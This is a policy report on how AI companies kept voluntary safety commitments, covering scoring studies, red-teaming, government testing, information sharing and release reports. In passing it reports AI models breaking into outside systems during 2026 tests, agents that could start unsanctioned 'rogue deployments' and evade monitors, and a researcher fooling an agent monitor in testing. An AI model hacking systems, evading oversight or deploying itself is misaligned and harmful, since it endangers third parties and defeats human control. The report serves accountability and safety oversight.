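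The 64.3% score for model reports combines high scores for describing the product with low scores for reporting on its safety and social effects. Four of the seven indicators cover a model's abilities, its limitations, and its appropriate and inappropriate uses. Companies earned 86% of the available points on these, and all sixteen described what their models could do, which they had a commercial incentive to do. They earned only 35% on the other three indicators, which cover safety evaluations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing (attempts to make the model misbehave). Only five companies published safety evaluations that met the standard, which required tests for severe risks such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Simple tests for toxic language or bias did not count.

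The average score of 34.4% for flaw reporting understates how many companies kept the promise. The promise required only one of two options, but Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta got half marks for taking just one. If either option counts as enough, eight of the sixteen companies (50%) kept the promise. The other eight did neither, which is a poor result for a promise that is easy to keep and that companies have good reason to publicise once they have kept it.

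Weight security has the lowest average score. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each passed two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google each passed one. The other companies scored zero, including Inflection, which described encryption and access controls to the Brennan Center a few weeks after the cutoff. Its zero reflects how little it had published by December 2024 and isn't evidence that it protected its weights badly. For much of this commitment, the public record doesn't show whether companies complied.

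### Two scores that mislead

Content labelling has by far the highest average, at 92.2%. But the commitment covers only audio and visual content, and half the companies had no flagship model that produced either. Wang and colleagues automatically gave these companies (Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI) one point on each of the four indicators. Those four points make up more than a third of the total for Inflection, Palantir and Scale AI. Amazon also got an automatic point for audio because its Nova models did not generate it.

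Without the automatic passes, the average overall score falls to 48.7% and Anthropic's lead over Google almost disappears (last column of the table of companies). The eight companies that made audio or images still averaged about 84% on content labelling, higher than the average for any other commitment. Six of them got full marks, Stability AI missed one point and Apple got no points.

The other misleading result is on the indicator for joining a forum. All sixteen companies passed because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group set up by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency. Counting this membership is a fair reading of the commitment, which only requires companies to establish or join a body that works on shared standards. But the same membership earned every company a pass, so readers learn almost nothing from the result, which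 made up a quarter of Apple's total score.

All sixteen companies passed the indicator for belonging to a forum, but Wang and colleagues did not treat membership in the consortium as evidence that companies shared information. They found no sign that members exchanged sensitive information about risks, or that companies used the consortium to give the government information that was not already public. Only OpenAI and Anthropic (12.5%) passed the indicator for sharing information with government, because of agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

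### Why the averages do not match

The mean score differs between versions of the paper. It is 52% in the abstract on Wang and colleagues' journal page, 53% in the abstract of the full version and 54% in the abstract of the published conference paper. The body of both the full and the published versions gives 53.3%.

The company scores listed in the text add up to 252 points out of 480, or 52.5%. A chart in the full version, which shows every indicator for every company, has 256 points, or 53.3%. The four extra points belong to two companies:

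- Palantir has three more points in the chart. The researchers gave it an automatic pass on all three weight-security indicators because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. Its score with these points is 46.7%, not the 36.7% in the text.
- Scale AI has one more point in the chart, for sharing information with other companies. The written justification denies it that point, on the grounds that its partnerships were commercial.

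That accounts for 52% and 53%, but neither total gives 54%.

Palantir also explains a larger discrepancy in the average for weight security, which is 17% in the abstract and introduction of Wang and colleagues' published version but 22.9% in its results. Companies earned 11 of the 48 available points (22.9%) with Palantir's automatic pass and 8 (16.7%) without it.

The 22.9% figure cannot be right as the paper presents it. According to the same paragraph, eleven companies scored zero and the highest score was 66.7%. Even if the other five had all scored 66.7%, the average would be only 20.8%. The introduction names Palantir among the eleven zeros, so 17% fits the rest of the findings. If Palantir is left out because the promise did not apply to it, the average for the other fifteen is 17.8%.

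None of this changes the main findings, but anyone quoting the study should use 52.5% for the overall mean and 17% for weight security.

### How much a single point is worth

Some of the verdicts are hard to reconcile. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI all passed the indicator on external red-teaming because they took part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in 2023. But the commitment was to red-team every major release, and the event took place before Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI released the flagship models used to score them. Salesforce reported nineteen internal and two external red-teaming exercises but got no points for red-teaming because it had not described them in enough detail.

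The standard for reporting limitations also varied. Cohere passed because it listed the languages its model supports. Google passed with a short section at the end of a technical report. OpenAI failed because its o1 report discussed several safety problems but did not cover the model's limitations comprehensively.

On the indicator on addressing society's greatest challenges, Palantir passed because of a partnership with an energy company, while Amazon failed because its work with drug developers and on energy use was commercial. No company passed the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had started a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but OpenAI failed because the fund's description covered only AI's capabilities, not its nature, limitations or impact.

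The rule against outside evidence affected the top of the ranking. OpenAI got both points for flaw reporting, one of them based on a 2023 announcement that it was extending its bounty programme to problems with its models. In July 2024 Transformer reported that the programme excluded such problems. If the report was correct and the exclusion still applied in December, OpenAI would lose at least one point and its lead over Anthropic.

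The weighting affects the results too, since model reports count for seven points and flaw reporting for only two. In the full version, Wang and colleagues also give averages that assign all commitments the same weight. With equal weights, the overall mean is 49%, and Microsoft moves ahead of Google.

A difference of one or two points between companies therefore means very little. OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly level, as are the five companies that scored 36.7%. The gap between the Forum members and the other companies is more reliable, because several verdicts would have to change in the same direction to close it. Apple's last place is also secure, because it scored seven points below the next-lowest companies.

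### The authors' caveats and recommendations

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may reflect secrecy rather than inaction, and that they may have missed documents because companies take pages down or bury them deep in their websites. They also acknowledge that they judged only flagship models, although other models could fall under the commitments.

The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company did other things that worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. But its platforms use end-to-end encryption, which prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers ask whether commitments as vague as this one mean anything.

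The scores describe the companies at the end of 2024 and don't account for anything they have published or released since. The scores were already more than nine months old when the conference paper came out in October 2025.

Wang and colleagues end with three recommendations for governments that negotiate such pledges. The first is to write commitments that specify both the goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company had met it, such as how much red-teaming is sufficient. The details could go in an appendix to keep the main text readable. Precise commitments would have prevented many of the scoring problems above, though companies might be less willing to sign a promise they could clearly break.

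The second recommendation is to fit commitments to the companies that make them. Palantir, which does not appear to train frontier models, made the same promise about protecting weights as OpenAI. Governments could write different commitments for each company or each role in the supply chain. The White House did this in September 2024 with separate voluntary commitments on image-based sexual abuse, in which Meta and Microsoft have different duties because they run different kinds of platforms.

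The third is to let the public check. Companies could, for instance, publish a report six months after signing that explains what they did about each commitment and what they changed as a result. Several signatories had already published accounts of their progress, but the researchers found them vague and sometimes disagreed that the actions described met the commitments. They single out Anthropic's as a good model, a web page that lists every voluntary commitment the company has made, to the White House and elsewhere, next to what the company says it has done about each.

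## Red-teaming, government testing and information sharing

At the end of 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI could show that they tested their models for every danger on the White House list. By mid-2026, four companies were publishing detailed tests for most of those dangers, and outsiders were getting deeper access to unreleased models. But companies still choose most of the testers and control much of what the testers can publish. Very little public evidence shows what companies tell each other.

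### Which dangers companies test for

White House signatories promised to give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, tool use, self-replication and societal risks. In AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments, signatories affirm internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats", which probably leaves out everyday bias. Companies that signed only in Seoul, such as xAI, Mistral and Zhipu, therefore promised narrower red-teaming.

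The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index has the most detailed recent comparison. It compares what nine companies had disclosed by 3 June 2026 about their tests of one flagship model each. All but DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are signatories. In the table, "both" means the company and outsiders each ran tests. A dash means the institute found no published safety test, which does not prove there was none.

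| Company | Model | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | Deception and loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Company | Both | Both | Company |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Both | Both | Both | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Both | Both | Both | – |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | Company | Company | Company | Company |
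| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | – | – | – | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM 5 | – | – | – | – |

The same word in the table can describe very different amounts of work. For biology and chemistry, Anthropic had eleven expert red-teamers probe Opus 4.7 and gave it long virology tasks. xAI mostly ran Grok 4.1 through test questions and compared its scores with those of other models, without assigning it a risk level. Zhipu published a score on a public hacking benchmark, but the institute did not count it as risk assessment.

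Meta's biology and chemistry tests informed its decision to release Muse Spark, which was the purpose of the promise. Without safeguards, the model reached the level Meta calls "high risk", because Meta could not rule out that it would substantially help someone cause a catastrophe. Meta released it after concluding that safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower", although Meta was judging its own safeguards.

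There is less evidence on radiological risks. Google's questions and outside tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the specific tests the institute lists for the other companies are all biological or chemical.

Companies now treat self-replication mostly as part of a wider concern about losing control of a model. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Meta tested for it in 2024, but Meta's report on Muse Spark covers self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of the company's systems. OpenAI reported no evidence that GPT-5.5 had the long-range autonomy to self-exfiltrate successfully.

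This evidence largely omits two parts of the White House list, control of physical equipment and bias, so the index does not show whether companies complied on either. The institute has no indicator for studying what happens when a model controls physical equipment. Companies often give models tools during tests, such as a command line, to see their full capabilities, but that is a different kind of test. The institute's section on risk assessment covers manipulation but not bias.

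Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI also reported testing versions of their models with refusals reduced or removed. These tests help because if a model refuses a question about pathogens, testers learn that its safeguards worked but not whether it could have answered.

The institute's expert panel gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+, xAI a D-, and Mistral and Zhipu an F. On the panel's scale, a C means partial assessments with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment. The grades partly measure adequacy rather than compliance. One reviewer criticised the lack of controlled trials on whether the flagship models help people cause harm, but neither set of commitments requires such trials.

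Judged only on what they promised, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI complied in substance with the commitment to do their own testing for biological, chemical and hacking risks. The index does not cover the other nineteen signatories, including Amazon and Microsoft.

### How much outside testers see

OpenAI had a wide range of outside groups test GPT-5.5. Apollo Research tested for scheming, SecureBio for biological dangers and Irregular for hacking. The British and American government institutes also took part. Google used Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Meta named eight firms, including Scale AI, which also signed the White House commitments. Some, such as Deloitte, helped Meta design tests and interpret the results.

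Anthropic named only one outside tester of Opus 4.7, the UK AI Security Institute, which tested the model's hacking abilities and looked for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic also worked with the company Dyno Therapeutics on one of its biology tests, but the index does not list Dyno as an outside tester.

Outside testers get little time with models before release. Google and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous pre-release access they gave anyone was between two and three weeks. The institute's index has no figure for Anthropic or Meta.

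Access to the models themselves is better. Meta and OpenAI offered some testers a version without safety training or filters, and Google turned off the filters relevant to each tester's field. Anthropic let the British institute read the model's full chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Google, Meta and OpenAI let testers send more queries than ordinary customers can, but still set limits.

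The weakest point of the outside testing is its independence. Google pays its outside testers, and OpenAI offers to pay all of its testers, though some decline. Both companies say that payment never depends on the findings. The only testers OpenAI listed with no financial ties to it were METR and the two government institutes.

Companies also control much of what testers can publish. OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish pre-release test results. OpenAI and Google each have the final say on how their own model reports describe testers' work. Anthropic lets testers publish after a review in which it may remove material. Readers of these reports therefore cannot tell whether a tester wanted to be more critical.

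Timing is another problem. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time, while Meta's tests of its own model finished before wide internal use. The index's summary calls OpenAI the only company to disclose this timing, but the evidence sheet includes Meta's answer. Late tests can still stop a public release, but they can't prevent harm from internal use before they finish.

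Paragraph VIII of the Seoul text requires companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did so for risk assessment. Zhipu told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM 5 before release. Disclosing this partly meets paragraph VIII, whereas Mistral's silence does not. But releasing the model without having arranged external red-teaming is hard to reconcile with what Zhipu affirmed in Seoul, unless GLM 5 falls short of a frontier model.

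xAI's report on Grok 4.1 does not specify any outside testing either, yet the company does deal with outside testers. It is one of several that have provided access and usage credits to METR, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

### METR's reviews from inside the companies

Testing a model is different from checking the quality of the company's own tests. The Future of Life Institute found no sign that any of the nine companies had commissioned independent experts to check its tests for dangerous capabilities in its flagship model. METR has come closest to providing such a check.

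METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined what AI agents could do inside the companies that build them, a danger that tests before a public release tend to miss. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one.

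The public report concludes that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make such a deployment highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. METR expected rogue deployments to become harder to stop within months.

This was an advance in access. Every partnership on METR's list of evaluations from March 2023 to early April 2025 involved a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, so Google's and Meta's participation is new. The companies also had no right to approve the public report, unlike in some earlier arrangements.

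METR is frank about the limits:

- Any company could leave the exercise without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its private information. Readers therefore cannot know whether others started and dropped out.
- Companies could remove or anonymise private information about themselves. METR noted this in the report only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
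- METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main findings. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it needs the companies' goodwill to get access, and it acknowledges that this influenced its decisions. The report is good evidence that four companies gave METR access, but it is much less useful for judging which of them is the most careful.

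METR also did more in-depth work at individual companies. One researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving model to test the software that monitors its agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to do the same. In October 2026, METR reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood Research, had found several new weaknesses.

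METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the dangers from its models are under control. METR published reviews in March, May, October and November 2026, on sabotage, misalignment and the automation of AI research. Under paragraph VIII, companies should explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, and the public can see from these reviews how METR did so for Anthropic.

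The index's blank entry for Anthropic seems slightly harsh given these reviews. The entry concerns Opus 4.7, but METR had already reviewed other Anthropic risk assessments by the institute's June cutoff. METR's published updates include no comparable series of reviews for any other company, although it reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss in 2025.

### Access for government institutes

Neither set of commitments requires companies to let governments test their models, but giving a government institute early access is some of the best evidence that a company took its promises on testing and information sharing seriously.

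The American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. On 5 May 2026, now called CAISI, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements provide for tests before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had already renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Neither announcement included Amazon or Meta.

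MeriTalk reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that some of the testing is classified.

An agreement does not prove that a test took place. The US government has confirmed the agreements and given a total number of tests, but for particular models the evidence in the index comes mostly from the companies:

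| Company and model | Government testers named in the index | American agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK | August 2024 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | May 2026 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | None | None announced by May 2026 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | UK and US | August 2024 |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None | May 2026 |

OpenAI has the clearest record on government access. Anthropic gave the British institute an early version of Opus 4.7, but the index does not show whether CAISI also tested it. Google and xAI signed only recently, so their later models will be a fairer test. Even when a company confirms that it gave access, the results can stay private. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some testers do not want their full findings published, citing some of the two government institutes' work as an example.

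The rules for American testing have since become harder to follow. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026).

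Outsiders therefore could not tell which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it prevents sharing, the British institute could lose early access to American models, including those from the two companies that have most clearly provided such access.

### What companies tell each other

The second White House commitment also covered warning other companies. Companies have worked on the commitment mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, which had the same six members in June 2026 as at the end of 2024, according to congressional testimony by its executive director, Meserole (2026).

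The members signed an agreement on sharing information in March 2025, twenty months after the first White House signing. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025) sets out three categories:

- Vulnerabilities: flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- Threats: attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them, including who might be behind an attack.
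- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons, offensive hacking or a model's capacity to act autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary and limited to members. Before the agreement, the Forum tested briefings based on material that members were publishing, such as Anthropic's work on jailbreaks and OpenAI's threat reports. These briefings were useful, but much less so than private warnings would have been.

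The 2024 scores in Wang and colleagues' study credited all six members with sharing safety information, but the members did not sign the agreement that set out what they would share until three months after the study's cutoff.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had "successfully shared the covered information", including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (*Progress Update*, 2026). The Forum said this had helped companies make their models safer, but it did not name a company, describe a case or give any numbers. Its statement would be true even if one member had supplied nearly all the information and the other five had only received it.

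Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could report how many warnings members had sent, how many members had sent one and how often a recipient had fixed something as a result, without revealing any vulnerability. The six members have kept their promise to set up a forum, but it is unclear whether each of them uses it to warn the others.

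The other twenty signatories of the two sets of commitments are not part of this arrangement. The Forum says it intends to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes looser plans for governments, in which a developer may voluntarily and informally brief an agency on whatever the two sides agree is useful, leaving the company free to decide what to share.

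Three members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also want to set up an organisation for AI safety standards without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

### Who disclosed the 2026 break-ins

In the summer of 2026, several companies learned that models under test had broken into real outside systems. The information-sharing commitments were meant to get such incidents disclosed, so it matters who reported them first.

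In the best-known case, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, discovered in July that someone had broken into its systems the week before. OpenAI's models turned out to be responsible, according to the Norwegian news report *KI-giganter inngår samarbeid etter historisk dataangrep* in Teknisk Ukeblad.

OpenAI's early account described two models working together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) put the number of agents that joined the attack at about 700. The two accounts are compatible, because one model can run as many agents at once, but OpenAI's gave little idea of the scale. In September OpenAI disclosed six more reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models and promised to publish such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging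 Face breach* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models between 30 July and 9 September, after the Hugging Face case became public. It discussed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). UK government testers reported another case involving a Claude model.

Two other Forum members, Meta and Google, confirmed similar incidents. CNN revealed Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express revealed Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

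The White House and Seoul texts set no deadline for reporting an incident, so slow disclosure alone would not breach either. The Forum's agreement covers offensive hacking and autonomous models, but Hugging Face is not a member, so a warning shared only within the Forum would not have reached it. It is unclear what the companies told each other or their governments in private, or how soon.

Companies had been willing to report some misbehaviour privately before the summer. According to METR, some of the incidents it analysed for its risk report came from the companies themselves, and others came from published model reports and METR's own tests.

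## Publishing safety reports when a model is released

Model reports are public, unlike most warnings between companies, so anyone can check whether a report exists and how long after the model it appeared. By the end of 2024, only five of the sixteen White House signatories had published safety evaluations that met Wang and colleagues' standard. Three months later, Google released its best model without a report, which led to the best-known accusation that a company had broken the Seoul commitments. By late 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing long reports that covered dangerous capabilities, sometimes on the day of the model's release.

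### What the texts require

In the White House commitments, companies "commit to publish reports" on significant public releases, but the wording on contents is weaker, and safety results are only one of the things the reports "should include". The Seoul signatories affirmed that they would publicly report what their models can do, and paragraphs VII and VIII add commitments to be open about risk assessment and the role of outsiders.

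Neither text sets a deadline for publication, so a report published a month after the model's release is not late under the wording of either. But the White House text gives a reason for the reports: "users should understand the known capabilities and limitations" of the systems they use. Users can't learn this from an unpublished report, so a delay defeats the purpose of the commitment until the report is published.

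The texts also do not require companies to name their outside testers, or to give any government access to a model before release.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro from March to August 2025

TIME, Fortune and the campaign group PauseAI documented most of the events below. PauseAI's account, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, accompanied the open letter that ends the timeline.

- 25 March: Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model and published nothing about safety tests. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that the announcement did not contain the word "safety".
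- 2 April: A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".
- 3 April: Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was experimental. Google would publish one when the model was ready for its full launch. By then, Google had already offered the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.
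- 9 April: There was still no report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote that Google had not answered questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.
- 16 April (22 days after release): Google published a short model card. Fortune counted six pages and TIME eight. The card had a brief section on safety tests and did not mention outside testers.
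- 28 April (34 days): Google added a 17-page document with results from specific tests. It concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. It mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.
- Late June: Google published a longer technical report. According to PauseAI, none of the reports up to this point named the testers or disclosed whether governments had taken part.
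- 29 August (157 days): PauseAI's UK branch released a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google then told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The institute had received it only after the March release.

The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. Their letter called Google's conduct "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

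In April, Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". In August, it said it was fulfilling them, including the Seoul ones, and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI" during development. The claim about Gemini 2.5 is hard to reconcile with Google's admission that the institute received the model after release, although the institute may have tested it before Google launched the later versions.

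### Testing the charges

The letter concerned only the Seoul commitments, but journalists had already accused Google of breaking its White House promise to publish model reports. That promise almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Google claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The September 2023 version of the scope clause also covers the model, because it was Google's most capable yet.

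Google defended the delay by saying that the release was experimental. The White House text applies to "public releases" and has no exception for experimental ones. A model open to hundreds of millions of people is public, so Google owed a report. Because the text sets no deadline, the delay went against the purpose of the commitment but did not violate its wording.

Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro complied only nominally. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and noted that it lacked key results, such as those from red-teaming for bioweapon instructions (quoted in Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The document of 28 April supplied results on dangerous capabilities, so Google eventually complied in substance with that part of the promise.

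PauseAI based its own case on two paragraphs of the Seoul text. It accused Google of violating the spirit of paragraph I, under which companies assess risks before deployment, because the first report came late and did not mention outside testing. This is the weaker of the two charges, because paragraph I does not commit companies to publish their assessments, and they need to consider outside results only "as appropriate".

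Late publication is still indirect evidence about the tests. Bankston saw two possible explanations. Either Google had not finished testing when it released the model, or it had finished but was withholding the results until the full launch. Google's statements fit the second explanation, but nobody outside the company could check them, so it remains unclear whether Google properly assessed the risks before 25 March.

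The charge under paragraph VIII is stronger, because that paragraph names governments among the outsiders whose role companies promised to explain. Google's first card did not explain their role at all. The second document complied only nominally, because it mentioned "third-party external testers" without explaining how they took part. Google could reply that paragraph VIII does not require companies to name the outsiders or to explain their role separately for each model. But reporters had asked directly about government testing, and Google took more than four months to answer.

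Paragraph VII also calls for openness about risk assessment, except where the information is dangerous or commercially sensitive. That exception does not explain the delay, since Google's stated reason was that the model was experimental, and it published the test results five weeks later.

The British institute's late access drew the most attention, but it did not break either set of commitments. AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments defines a company's home government as that of the country where it is headquartered. Google's home government is therefore that of the United States, although DeepMind is in London, and the text does not promise early access even to a home government. Late access was still a step back, because Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate, and tests after release cannot inform the decision to release.

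The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name all outside testers with the dates of their tests. They seem to have recognized weaknesses in the Seoul text, which states none of these requirements explicitly.

### The letter and the spirit

The parliamentarians' letter also started an argument online. One critic pointed out that companies had promised to report publicly, but not on release day, and that Meta and xAI published much less than Google. The critic also thought the focus on public release was misplaced, since most of the risk comes from companies using models internally. A release-day deadline could make matters worse by pushing staff to rush their tests, the critic argued, and it would be better to allow companies an extra month.

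Defenders of the letter replied that people naturally take a promise to report on a model to mean a report when the model comes out, and that a company that meant "within two months" could have written that. Their main complaint, though, was that the delay suggested Google had not done the thorough pre-release testing it had promised. After learning about the British institute's late access, the critic agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments.

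The critic was right about the wording, but the defenders interpreted the promise as a whole better. The White House text describes adversarial testing as a way to judge a model's "fitness for deployment", so at least those results should exist before release, and reporting them should not take long. Google would also have missed the critic's more generous deadline by three days.

The White House commitment to publish safety reports covers only public releases, so a company can use a dangerous model internally for months without having to report on it to anyone.

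### Other late, short and missing reports

PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had singled out Google because DeepMind is based in Britain, not because it was the only offender. Four other releases from 2025 raised similar complaints:

| Release | What the company published | Within the July 2023 White House scope? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Deep Research | Report after 22 days | Arguable |
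| Meta, Llama 4 | Short model card | Arguable |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | No safety report | Probably not |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Nothing by 29 August | No, xAI never signed |

OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 but published the safety report later, after a delay exactly as long as the one for Google's first card. OpenAI said it had tested the tool rigorously, and it gave Transformer some information about the tests on request. It published the report even though it could have argued that a research tool is not a new model and needs none.

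Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and safety researchers criticised it for the same reason. Whether the commitments required Meta to publish a fuller report may depend on which version of the scope clause applied to the company.

GPT-4.1 shows how much the scope clause can exempt. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for it on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", given that OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. This was a fair reading of both versions of the clause, and the Seoul definition of frontier AI also allows it. But OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and its tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, all below the level at which it would have withheld the model. As Kahn and Nolan note, without a report nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed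 that level.

xAI's was the worst case. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, and by 29 August, at least four weeks later, it had not published any safety report. xAI had signed only the Seoul commitments, so it owed none of the specific contents on the White House list, but it had still promised to report on its models. Unless Grok 4 fell short of the frontier, this was non-compliance as of that date. Google had at least published test results within five weeks.

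### Reports on the models of late 2026

Reporting by the leading companies is now much faster. The table shows recent releases by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Models | Release in 2026 | Report | Days between | Covers dangerous capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November | 17 November | 0 | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | By 11 November | 2 at most | Yes |
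| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September, to a few partners | 13 October | 13 | Yes |

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November, on the release date given in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). The card covers biological and chemical dangers, hacking, and the models' ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI had also published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on release day in September.

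OpenAI treated Sol, the cheaper of the two November models, very differently from GPT-4.1. It could have called Sol a non-frontier model and published nothing on it. Instead, it tested both November models and rated both "Critical" for hacking and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It rated only Astra High for self-improvement. Sol's ratings also show a flaw in the White House scope clause, which can exempt a model for being weaker than another from the same company, even when the company considers the two equally dangerous for hacking.

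Anthropic announced its latest models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while only approved organisations can use Mythos. Two days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed their system card in detail in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The card covers biological threats, hacking and autonomy, and includes a report by METR. Mowshowitz was dissatisfied with parts of it, and in one heading he accuses Anthropic of gaslighting readers about a risk from autonomous models.

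These reports can also contain bad news about the company's models. In the system card for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in which models misbehaved during hacking tests.

Google's 13 days need explaining because it first gave Gemini 4 Argon only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, as Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*. That was not a public release, so it did not trigger the White House promise. Google published its safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on 13 October. The full *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from the same month, assesses chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking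 risks. It also covers independent outside testing and whether the model might deliberately underperform in tests. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not mention outside testing.

Google announced a stronger successor to Argon on 28 October in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) and made it generally available on 10 November (*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, Kavukcuoglu, 2026). The interval for Argon is not evidence about Carbon. In April 2025, Google told Fortune that it would publish a full safety report "once per model family", and if it still follows that rule, it might treat the Argon report as covering Carbon too. The White House text has no such rule, and a new model that surpasses the frontier needs its own report because it can have dangerous abilities that its predecessor lacked.

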